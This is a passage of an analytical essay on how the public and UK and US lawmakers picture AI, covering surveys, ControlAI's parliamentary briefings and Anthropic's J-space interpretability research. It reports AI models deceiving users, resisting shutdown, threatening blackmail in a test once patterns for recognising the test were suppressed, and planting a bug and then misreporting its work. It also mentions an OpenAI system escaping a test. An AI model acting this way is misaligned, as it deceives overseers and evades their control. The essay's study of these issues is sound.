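Age differences are another hint that the pictures coexist. In the metaphor study, people over 38 were more likely than younger people to compare AI to a friend, and in the Searchlight data, older people were more likely to think that programmers had written its rules. The surveys used different samples, so they don't prove that the same people held both views, but they make it hard to argue that thinking of AI as programmed software keeps people from thinking of it as a companion. Lee's two attitudes in 1963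 were independent of each other, which also suggests that such views can coexist.

The 10% figure for the brain also counts only people who offered that comparison unprompted, as the first that came to mind. If a pollster asked whether AI is "like a brain", many more might agree, but neither study shows how many.

The metaphor data are also getting old. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and half of them used AI chatbots, according to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*. That was up from 33% in the summer of 2024, when Cheng and colleagues were finishing their survey. It is not known whether the new users compare AI to the same things, although the Searchlight answers suggest that using chatbots does not by itself change the belief that they draw on a database.

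### Confidence and tested knowledge

People rate their understanding of AI more highly than their answers to factual questions justify. In the same month as the Searchlight survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 16% of 1,128 US citizens said they understood what AI is "a great deal" and another 46% "a fair amount". In total, 62% felt reasonably well informed, compared with the 28% who could pick out what a chatbot does. Among those under 30, 34% said they understood AI a great deal, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over.

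The comparison is a little unfair, because a person can know what AI is without knowing how it works. A stricter question gives a lower figure. In a poll published in May 2024, only 32% of Americans said they were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024, *What does the public think about AI?*).

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of Americans said in August 2026 that they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. The researchers also asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and found a gap between how much people knew and how much they thought they knew.

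Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. They said whether AI already had each of a series of abilities, would have it within some number of years, or never would. The pollsters graded 16 answers, and 24% of people got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Most people knew that AI can recommend films and translate text. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

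High scorers used AI no more than the general public did, and they mostly described their knowledge as basic or working. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge held views more like those of low scorers. For instance, 25% of the self-described experts thought something would prevent the development of AI that matches skilled human experts, compared with 26% of low scorers and 8% of high scorers.

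The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and the quiz scores depend on which answers were counted as correct. Specialists describe whether a system "can deceive" in different ways, and two of the items that people most often missed concern dangers that the institute warns about. A high score therefore partly measures familiarity with one side's concerns. But the gap between claimed and tested knowledge also appears when the questions have nothing to do with danger, so the choice of questions does not fully explain it.

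All this makes self-rated understanding a poor guide for anyone who wants to know what the public believes. It matters for policy too, because someone who feels sure of the basics has little reason to look for a better explanation. (What lawmakers believe is a separate question, and the evidence on it is of a different kind.)

### What people take "AI" to mean

Polls about AI are hard to interpret because people may understand the term differently. In May 2024, the AI products Americans knew best were Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri, according to Dupont and colleagues, and only 13% regularly used a chatbot built on a language model. Many people who gave an opinion of "AI" that year may have been thinking of a voice assistant.

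This could explain why people in the poll thought that AI models were good at maths and had perfect memories but were weak at common sense and at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues comment that this is almost the opposite of the truth about language models. It is a reasonable description of a voice assistant, which can do sums and set reminders but offers little comfort. Their comment is also partly out of date, since the newest models are far better at maths than those of 2024.

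The metaphor study asked about "AI" without saying which kind, and some participants were evidently not thinking of chatbots, since the robot theme includes a humanoid machine like the Terminator. When YouGov asked what was most likely to cause human extinction, it deliberately combined robots and AI in one option, "Robots / artificial intelligence", which 16% chose. That figure doesn't show how many of them were worried about language models.

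Other pollsters define AI for respondents, which can shape the picture of AI that the poll then measures. Eom and colleagues told respondents that AI lets machines "learn" and change, and that some of these technologies can work without human supervision. Their examples included self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and music recommendations. Later in the questionnaire, they defined generative AI as a type of AI that creates new content by learning patterns from existing data, and called it "a tool".

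The same respondents then rated both AI and generative AI on a five-point scale. For risk to society, 48.6% put AI in the top two categories, compared with 40.3% for generative AI. The share choosing the top two categories of benefit was also lower for generative AI, at 21.7% compared with 25.5% for AI. The difference in perceived risk could mean that people find the broader technology more frightening, but the answer labels may explain both differences. In the published tables, the top two answers are "mostly" and "very" for AI, but "very" and "extremely" for generative AI. If respondents saw those labels, the stronger wording alone could have lower both figures for generative AI. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the meaning of the word "AI" matters.

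Bryson Gillette's survey is a somewhat better test because it asked respondents parallel questions about two hypothetical kinds of AI, one that performs as well as skilled human experts and one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. For expert-level AI, 56% said that it should not be developed at all, or only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, 64% said so. But the description of superhuman AI also included the claim that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which is alarming to read just before giving an opinion. A cleaner test would give random groups the same questions and change only the definition.

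### Whether developers understand their own systems

None of these surveys asks people whether they think AI's developers understand how it works, and a limited search, mostly of American polls, found no survey that does. This is a large gap, because AI's technical opacity most directly contradicts the belief that somebody understands it.

The closest question comes from Eom and colleagues, who found that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% took neither side. Someone could agree because they think programmers wrote the rules, because they mean that a chatbot waits for instructions, or because they believe people ought to remain in charge. In the same set of questions, 65.3% agreed that these systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, which is hard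 to reconcile with the view that they only follow orders. At least some respondents must have agreed with both statements, since the shares total more than 100%.

On another item, 24.5% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems are transparent about how they produce content, and 46.3% disagreed. The answers do not show why people disagreed. They may have done so because companies keep secrets, because chatbots rarely explain themselves, or because they had heard that nobody can fully explain the systems.

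These figures allow only a guess about whether people think AI's developers understand how it works. The 33% who think that programmers wrote the rules for AI probably assume that those programmers know what the rules are. The 39% who know that it learned from text might think that its developers understand it or that they don't, because the phrase "read huge amounts of text" doesn't imply that the result is hard to understand.

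Dupont and colleagues came closest to asking whether people think anyone can explain how AI models work. They told their readers that even leading experts do not fully understand this, but they asked respondents only about their own ability to explain the models. Two-thirds were not confident that they could. No survey has measured how many of those people assumed that somebody else could.

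## What lawmakers believe when they are briefed

A limited search found no survey that asked legislators whether AI developers understand their own systems. The fullest accounts of how lawmakers picture AI come from campaigners who have briefed them.

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. It began briefing UK parliamentarians in September 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026. She gave 126 to parliamentarians directly and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

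Parliamentarians were "very surprised", she writes, to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down, no engineer programmed them to. They had apparently assumed that engineers programmed everything a system does. This programmed-software model is sensible for most of the software legislators have used, but it suggests the wrong remedy for AI. If somebody had written the deception into the program, Parliament could require the company to delete those lines. A trained model contains no such lines, so the company would have to alter its weights instead.

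In May 2025, after meeting just over 70 parliamentarians, García Martínez described other assumptions in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". Some people thought that a system could scheme only if it were conscious or evil. A staff member said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Only the belief about scheming concerns what happens inside an AI system, and it comes from comparing AI to a person, so evidently not all of lawmakers' mistakes come from thinking of AI as ordinary software.

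### "Grown, not built"

García Martínez corrects the belief about engineers by quoting *The Compendium*, a 2024 document by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues: "AI is grown, not built." She explains that engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a neural network learns from data, and looking inside it gives little insight into how it works. She also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said on a podcast that people now understand "maybe" 3% of how AI systems work.

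The explanation is right about the main point, but it introduces neural networks as "inspired by the structure and function of the human brain". A listener may therefore stop comparing them to ordinary software and start comparing them to a brain. The 3% figure was a passing remark, and there is no agreed unit for measuring such understanding.

The word "grown" can also mislead people in the opposite direction. Developers still choose what to train a system on and what to reward, but someone who remembers only the slogan might conclude that they have little influence over how it behaves. That would be an unfortunate conclusion for a legislator, because a law could regulate those choices.

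García Martínez uses short phrases because parliamentarians who support a campaign have to explain why in their own words, and she finds them reluctant to speak about anything they cannot easily repeat. They also have little time to speak. When the Lords debated superintelligence on 29 January 2026, the advisory limit was four minutes a speech.

### Reports from Congress

García Martínez found her experience much like that of Mass_Driver, an American advocate who posts online under that name. In *We're Not Advertising Enough* (May 2025), Mass_Driver described meetings with congressional offices where people did not know facts the advocate considered basic. In December 2024 at least five offices, including some of Judiciary Committee members, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025 a member of the House of Representatives did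 not know that large language models "aren't naturally human-interpretable". In April the director of a district office asked for materials explaining what a data centre is.

Only the second of these reports is about how AI works. It concerns one Representative, who may have thought that engineers could read a model like any other program, or may never have considered the matter. The whistleblower example is about employment law. The district director may have known what a data centre is and wanted something to give to constituents. Mass_Driver chose these examples to argue that AI policy needs more advocates in Washington, so they are weak evidence of how common such gaps in knowledge are.

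### Staff time and sources of information

Lawmakers have little help with technical subjects. According to García Martínez, an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mostly handle constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the Lords have none. She estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as getting help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. Judging by the regular users in the Searchlight survey, using a chatbot probably taught the parliamentarians little about how it works.

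Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. There are no figures on this because MPs do not have to disclose such meetings. Ministers do, and in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post assessing ControlAI's campaign, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

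Members with a particular interest in AI also have other sources. In two Lords debates in January 2026, speakers mentioned notes from the Library, a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and conversations with colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and a research centre at Glasgow University. Ministers can also call on the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models by then.

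### How good the evidence from briefings is

García Martínez and Mass_Driver both campaign for a living or for a cause, and both were arguing for more campaigning. Accounts of lawmakers who know very little and learn quickly support that argument. Both would naturally remember the meetings where an explanation worked, though this is no reason to think that either of them made anything up.

The parliamentarians also selected themselves by agreeing to meet. García Martínez first approached people with a known interest in AI, then found that writing to strangers worked better than she had expected. It is hard to say which way this biases her sample. People who accept a 45-minute introduction may be more curious about AI than their colleagues, but those who already understand it have less reason to accept. She also met fewer than one in ten of the 650 members of the House of Commons.

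The larger problem is that she did not measure anyone's beliefs. She does not report how many people were surprised that no engineer had programmed the behaviour, and the figure of 80–85% is her own estimate. She warns that parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she judges their interest by what they do afterwards. The same caution should apply to their surprise. A short questionnaire before each briefing, and again a few months later, would have shown whether people believed engineers had programmed the behaviour and whether the correction lasted.

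Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had a more mixed experience at Evidence Week 2026, where academics give parliamentarians and their staff very short briefings. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) reports that some visitors already knew the subject in detail, while others were new to many of the concepts. These researchers were not campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, so their experience is a useful check on ControlAI's. But their visitors were also self-selected, and the briefings were about the UK's access to advanced AI, so the visitors' detailed knowledge was of infrastructure and the industry. Someone with that knowledge may still believe that programmers write a chatbot's answers.

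García Martínez also found that a member's background in computer science, or having a child who worked in technology, affected the conversation more than party did. She had expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently.

### What members said in Parliament

Parliament's official record gives better evidence of how members describe AI, although speeches may reflect a briefing note more than the speaker's beliefs. On 8 January 2026, according to Hansard (2026), Baroness Foster told the Lords that she understood modern AI systems to be "not built in a piece-by-piece fashion, like a machine, but grown", which is ControlAI's explanation almost word for word. She concluded that nobody understands these systems, including their developers. That is too broad, because developers do understand how they train them. In the same debate, Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3% figure.

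Three weeks later Lord Clement-Jones combined the two points. Hansard records him saying that Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%" of how current systems work. He omitted Amodei's "maybe", which Goldsmith had kept. He added that AI systems are "grown through processes their creators cannot interpret". This is nearly the reverse of the truth, because the creators understand the process but cannot interpret the network it produces.

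Twenty members other than ministers spoke in the two debates, and only these three said outright that developers understand little of how current systems work. ControlAI's explanation had reached the Lords by January 2026, but most speakers who worried about superintelligence instead cited warnings from scientists and company executives, or experiments in which a model had tried to blackmail an engineer.

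Lawmakers can also be alarmed about AI while still thinking of it partly as ordinary software. Lord Strasburger, who called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope", defined misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer match human interests. That wording suggests a machine that had the right goals until something altered them. Researchers usually worry that training may never have produced the intended goals.

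Some members knew much more about AI than you would expect from the briefing reports. Lord Tarassenko explained a five-level scale from Google DeepMind that separates AI built for one task from general AI, and used it to argue that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was already superhuman at that task. He then described how widely leading researchers disagree about when general superintelligence might arrive. Viscount Camrose had taken his first university course on AI in 1999.

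Tarassenko concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham accepted that AI might pursue goals different from people's, but he was more afraid that North Korea would develop advanced AI first. Both rejected the policy Lord Hunt had proposed with ControlAI's support, though neither seemed to be making the mistake ControlAI set out to correct. A better understanding of AI may change what lawmakers think a law could do, but it does not determine which law they will support.

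### From a signed statement to a bill

ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. According to the statement, Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and superintelligence would compromise national and global security. About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025 supported the statement. More than 100 had done so by February 2026, and the total reached 125 on 5 May, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

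The statement does not mention how AI works. A member could sign it while believing that programmers wrote every line of ChatGPT, so the signatures are not evidence of how many people changed their mental model of AI. García Martínez's account suggests other reasons for signing. Early in a briefing, she shows people the list of experts who signed the extinction warning and watches them take in the names. Once 40 to 50 parliamentarians had joined, colleagues began to introduce one another and more constituents wrote in, which made it easier to win new supporters.

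In the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence and what effect it would have. According to Hansard, the minister, Lord Leong, replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He said the government would legislate "where necessary", but carefully.

The campaign then turned to legislation, and ControlAI helped to draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, and a cross-party group proposed it on 18 March. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Baroness Foster had used much the same terms in a January speech, in which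 she thanked ControlAI for its support.

On 8 September, Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had written. It would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that it would also restrict the technical steps that lead to them, create criminal offences with fines or prison sentences, and require the government to seek an international ban. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one able to damage national security by getting round or disabling human authorities. This definition does not depend on whether anyone understands how the system works inside.

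Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI is a private member's bill, which an individual MP proposes without government backing. Few such bills become law, and members often use them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government does not consider the ban the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures on national security. That was still the position in the latest coverage found, from September 2026, when Sobel had introduced the bill and it had little chance of passing.

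### How much the briefings caused

Lgonza and a co-author rank ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient they found in recent British politics. They compared it with eight others. The closest match, the climate campaign Zero Hour, won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months, or about 94 a year, and the team that briefed politicians had only about three full-time staff.

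ControlAI's lead in pace over Zero Hour is far smaller on a stricter count. The 16 months run from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. If we count from September and leave out the devolved legislatures, because Zero Hour's total includes only MPs and peers, ControlAI gained about 56 supporters a year. This is still faster than Zero Hour, and on a much less familiar subject.

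The assessment is also not independent, as its authors acknowledge. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied their data and commented on a draft, and they conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding. They report that about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. But they have no comparable group of politicians who were not briefed, so the figure does not show how many would have come to the same view from the news. They leave open whether support in Parliament will lead to new law.

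The news was dramatic enough to have had an effect. In his question for the debate on 8 January, Lord Fairfax quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. García Martínez herself names sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as outside causes. By July, when Ahmed interviewed Berger for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), one of OpenAI's systems had escaped a test and attacked another company, and a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet.

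Interest in regulating AI also predates the campaign. Lord Holmes introduced a bill on AI regulation in November 2023, and it reached its third reading in the Lords in May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*. Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years.

ControlAI contributed most clearly to the wording of the 2026 debates and proposals. It wrote Sobel's bill, contributed to his amendment, and helped several members, including Fairfax, with their speeches. Fairfax thanked it when he opened the January debate, but his concern was much older. He first spoke about the subject in the Lords in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*.

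## What the brain analogy implies about expert knowledge

A listener who leaves a briefing like ControlAI's thinking that AI "works like a brain" may conclude that engineers copied a real brain and understand both, or that AI is as mysterious as the brain and research won't change that. Some listeners will expect the system to want what people want. Others will reason that they trust their doctor without knowing anything about the doctor's neurons, so it hardly matters whether anyone can explain a chatbot.

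Each of these conclusions starts from something true, but nobody knows how common they are. Cheng and colleagues found that about a tenth of Americans' metaphors for AI compared it to a brain. They did not ask what people inferred from the comparison.

### Whether engineers copied the brain

Engineers borrowed from the brain by using McCulloch and Pitts's drastic simplification of a nerve cell. They had no blueprint of how a brain writes a sentence or adds two numbers, and whatever does those things in a language model came from training. Gyges observes that this leaves AI researchers in the odd position of having to reverse-engineer systems they built themselves, when people normally reverse-engineer a product because somebody else made it and won't explain it.

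Engineers do not always know why their own design choices work, either, even though they can describe every part of a network's architecture. They may have chosen a part only because it did well in trials. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another page of the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a small component called SwiGLU. Its inventors found it by a kind of blind testing, offered no explanation for its success and jokingly attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

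### Wishful mnemonics

AI researchers were misleading themselves with names long before chatbots existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these labels wishful mnemonics. Such a label is a mnemonic because it reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for, and it is wishful if the code doesn't do that.

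*wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". Such a researcher may mislead many people, most of all himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher rename the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine writes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short appreciation of McDermott's paper, that McDermott admitted to making the same kinds of mistake.

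In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revived the phrase to name one of four fallacies that she thinks lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that the program is "reading", and can then easily believe, without checking, that it does much the same as a human reader. In slides for a 2022 talk, Mitchell listed "neural networks" and "deep learning" among the modern examples, along with test sets with names like "reading comprehension".

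McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" allows that a program might deserve its label. The name "neural network" does not by itself prove that a network resembles a brain, but a trained network could still resemble one in some respects, and researchers can check whether it does.

### A structure that resembles a workspace in the brain

The best evidence for the analogy so far comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from global workspace theory, an influential account of how the brain handles information. According to the theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel, mostly without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available to all of these systems, and a person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with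 it.

To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers searched for internal patterns that the model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the network's state at one point in a text would alter its final state there and at later points. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

J is a large table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Multiplying an internal state by J, then applying the step that normally turns the model's final state into words, gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point. The averaging used to compute J separates what the model can generally talk about from what it is about to write. The researchers called the set of these patterns the J-space.

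When the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered "8". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the J-space as Claude worked out the answer, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so Claude was evidently using the same pattern for several tasks.

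Other abilities bypassed the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers deleted the most active contents of the J-space, Claude could still write fluently and find facts in a text, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. People likewise speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, but have to concentrate to do a sum.

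This structure emerged in training without anyone designing it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. Dehaene acknowledges that he used Claude to help with the first draft of their response. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. His replication is the stronger endorsement because he works for a competitor and ran his own experiments.

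Gurnee and colleagues compare Claude to the brain in function and do not claim that it has the brain's architecture. Signals in the brain's workspace loop back through the same circuits over time, while information in Claude passes once through a fixed series of layers for each token. They found no clearly separate specialist systems in Claude. Human thoughts also include images and planned movements, while the J-space consists of patterns for words, partly because the method searches for words.

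Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, accept that Claude has some patterns it can report on and reason with, but they want more evidence that these form a single workspace. They note that the method selects patterns that affect later output, which could partly explain why those patterns have wide influence. They also describe the theory's account of the brain as uncertain and contested, so a structure that matches the theory may not match a brain. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the experiments shows that Claude feels anything.

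The spider experiment passes McDermott's renaming test, because it is just as convincing when the structure is called "J-space", a name almost as neutral as "G0034". Whether the structure should also be called a workspace depends on open questions. Nanda considers the workspace comparison the least interesting claim in the paper.

### Reading a network and explaining it

These experiments are also the best reason to doubt that AI must be as unknowable as the brain. Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping one thought for another like this "remains a dream for neuroscientists". AI researchers can read every weight in a network, change any of them, and rerun the same prompt from the same starting point as often as they like. Neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of the cells in a living human brain, and they cannot reset it after an experiment.

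But this access is not an explanation. A readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three. The method misses many concepts that have no single-token name, produces little interpretable output in roughly the first third of the network, and sometimes produces words that the researchers cannot interpret. Gurnee and colleagues have also not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space. Nanda says that the method finds the variables a model uses rather than the algorithm that computes them.

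Gyges makes a serious argument that some of the explanation may never come, because a complex problem may have an inherently complex solution. Any correct explanation of a perfectly efficient network would be as large as the network itself, and nobody could hold it in mind. This is a conjecture about future systems. Researchers could say what much of Claude's J-space was for, which is some evidence against the bleakest version of the conjecture for present systems. But the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and most of what Claude does fluently depends on the rest.

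In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than those researchers know about their AIs, despite having far worse access. This goes further than calling brains and AI equally mysterious. They say the reason is that neuroscience is much older and better funded, and that interpretability seems to be hard. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people, and 0.01% as much money, as the work on making AI more capable. They cite no neuroscientist in support of the comparison and propose no way to measure it.

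Whether neuroscientists understand brains better than AI researchers understand their networks depends on the kind of knowledge. AI researchers know the exact strength of every connection in their networks and the exact rule that set it, and neuroscientists know neither for a human brain. Neuroscientists seem to know more about large-scale organisation. Dehaene and Naccache describe what happens when a person becomes aware of an image. About a quarter of a second after it appears, activity suddenly spreads across much of the brain and sustains itself, whereas an unnoticed image produces only a brief, local wave. Gurnee and colleagues borrowed their theory from neuroscience, which somewhat supports MIRI's view that neuroscience had more to offer. But AI researchers can now find one particular thought and replace it, which neuroscientists can't do. MIRI's claim is plausible as a judgement about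 knowledge built up over decades, but it can't be tested as an overall ranking, and Yudkowsky and Soares made it before the 2026 experiments.

### Human motives

People have some reason to expect a brain-like machine to have human motives, because language models learn from text that people wrote. To predict the next line of an argument between Alice and Bob, a model has to keep track of what each of them would say. Gyges infers that a good model must run something like a thin simulation of a person, and can therefore imitate some human traits.

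The contents of the J-space can look surprisingly human. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy out a sentence while not thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept usually appeared there anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in the readout in 93% of trials, and "damn" did so in 82%. For the same model before it was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

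The researchers suggest that Claude was registering a lapse, which is a weaker claim than saying it was annoyed with itself, and they call even this speculative. They have not shown that the lapse caused the words to appear, since the instruction alone could have done so. A pattern for "damn" also makes the model more likely to write "damn", which is very different from being annoyed.

Another reason for caution is that the model already had a J-space before it was trained as an assistant, but did not seem to favour any particular point of view until that training added one. In humans, thought rarely occurs without a sense of self. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body to signal pleasure or pain.

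Some of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed made the opposite mistake and decided that a system without human motives cannot do anything sinister. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. A safety tester can act on that finding without settling what the model wants, or whether it wants anything.

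Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar complaint about people who dismiss the danger because AI is "just math". They reply in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* that human thought is an enormous amount of biochemistry.

### Trusting what nobody understands

People trust doctors and pilots without understanding their brains, and an online argument from 2023 is largely about how far that reasoning extends to AI. Ruthenis (2023), in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, claimed that the public still thinks of AI as a set of hand-written rules and assumes that some human programmed and understands each thing ChatGPT can do. He expected people to be much more worried if they knew otherwise, and recommended the message "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes" to anyone campaigning for regulation.

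Ruthenis said he had no hard data, only a strong impression from online discussions and from talking to people with little interest in AI. The Searchlight survey later supported part of his claim, since a third of its respondents thought programmers wrote the rules. Some people replied that he was crediting the public with too definite a picture. One had a relative in photo editing whose customers did not know what a file was, and argued that many people see every computer as a magic box. Such people may have no belief about programmers for a campaign to correct.

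Other replies accepted the facts but disputed their importance. One commenter distinguished planes, bridges and the Linux operating system, whose behavior engineers can readily explain, from trained AI models, which the commenter grouped with plant cultivars and most medicines. The commenter thought it would be at least a little misleading to tell the public that "we have no idea" how medicines work, and that the same was true of AI.

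A commenter called 1a3orn argued more fully that people can predict or manage systems without tracing every step in them. Examples include the weather, burning rocket exhaust, the immune system and another person's brain. People understand all of these well enough to rely on that understanding in decisions such as boarding a plane. An engineer can redesign a rocket even though they cannot steer its exhaust once it is alight. Similarly, developers can control a model through its training even if they cannot usefully edit the finished weights. 1a3orn thought safety researchers should put more effort into how models generalise from their training data and less into looking inside them.

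Ruthenis replied that people are comfortable with a technology for several reasons at once, and that with AI, one of the main reasons is the belief that it is "just software" and that somebody understands it completely. Telling them that it is actually as chaotic as the weather or as moody as a human brain would hardly reassure them. Putting AI in the same category as medicines also does not make it as safe as they are.

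Ruthenis has the stronger argument about trust, mainly because the comparisons leave out why people trust the things AI is compared to. One participant noted that a medicine endangers only those who take it, and that a new plant variety will not resist control in unfamiliar ways. Another recalled that genetically engineered crops did frighten the public, and thought that thousands of years of experience with plant breeding had partly calmed people. Trust in a doctor also depends on long experience with human beings, whose wishes are mostly recognisable and whose abilities have limits. People have much less basis for trusting an AI system that is new and might become more capable than any person.

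1a3orn has a good point about control, and an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports it. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on the reflections it might write if somebody interrupted a task and asked about its principles, but never on how to do the task. They tested it on 27 long records of work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. Claude had to report on the work, and a second model scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, so the researchers had changed the model's behaviour by choosing what to train it on.

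Training let the researchers control the model's behavior, but they would not have known what it had altered without looking inside the model. After the training, patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space, and suppressing patterns of this kind raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, suppression reversed only part of the improvement.

### Brain, software, grown, black box

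AI is software in the sense that it is a program that runs on ordinary computers, and a company can copy it exactly, replace it or switch it off. It is also partly right to say that developers "program" a chatbot to refuse certain requests, as one reply to Ruthenis argued, because they deliberately train it to do so. But the word "software" misleads people when a system does something strange. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 3 began calling itself MechaHitler. Someone who thinks of ordinary software would assume that an engineer had told it to. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the other possibility, that the company was pushing the model in some different direction and could not predict the effect. They consider both bad, but in different ways, and a regulator would need to know which had happened.

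"Grown" allows for that kind of accident, because it conveys that nobody chose the details. Another person who replied to Ruthenis, and who had given talks about AI safety to audiences from students to politicians, preferred "we GROW AI" to "black box" because it was more intuitive. The phrase groups ChatGPT with genetic engineering and medicines rather than with PowerPoint, but it leaves out the developers' choices. "Trained, not designed", another suggestion from the same discussion, acknowledges the developers' role, but "not designed" isn't quite accurate because they do design the architecture.

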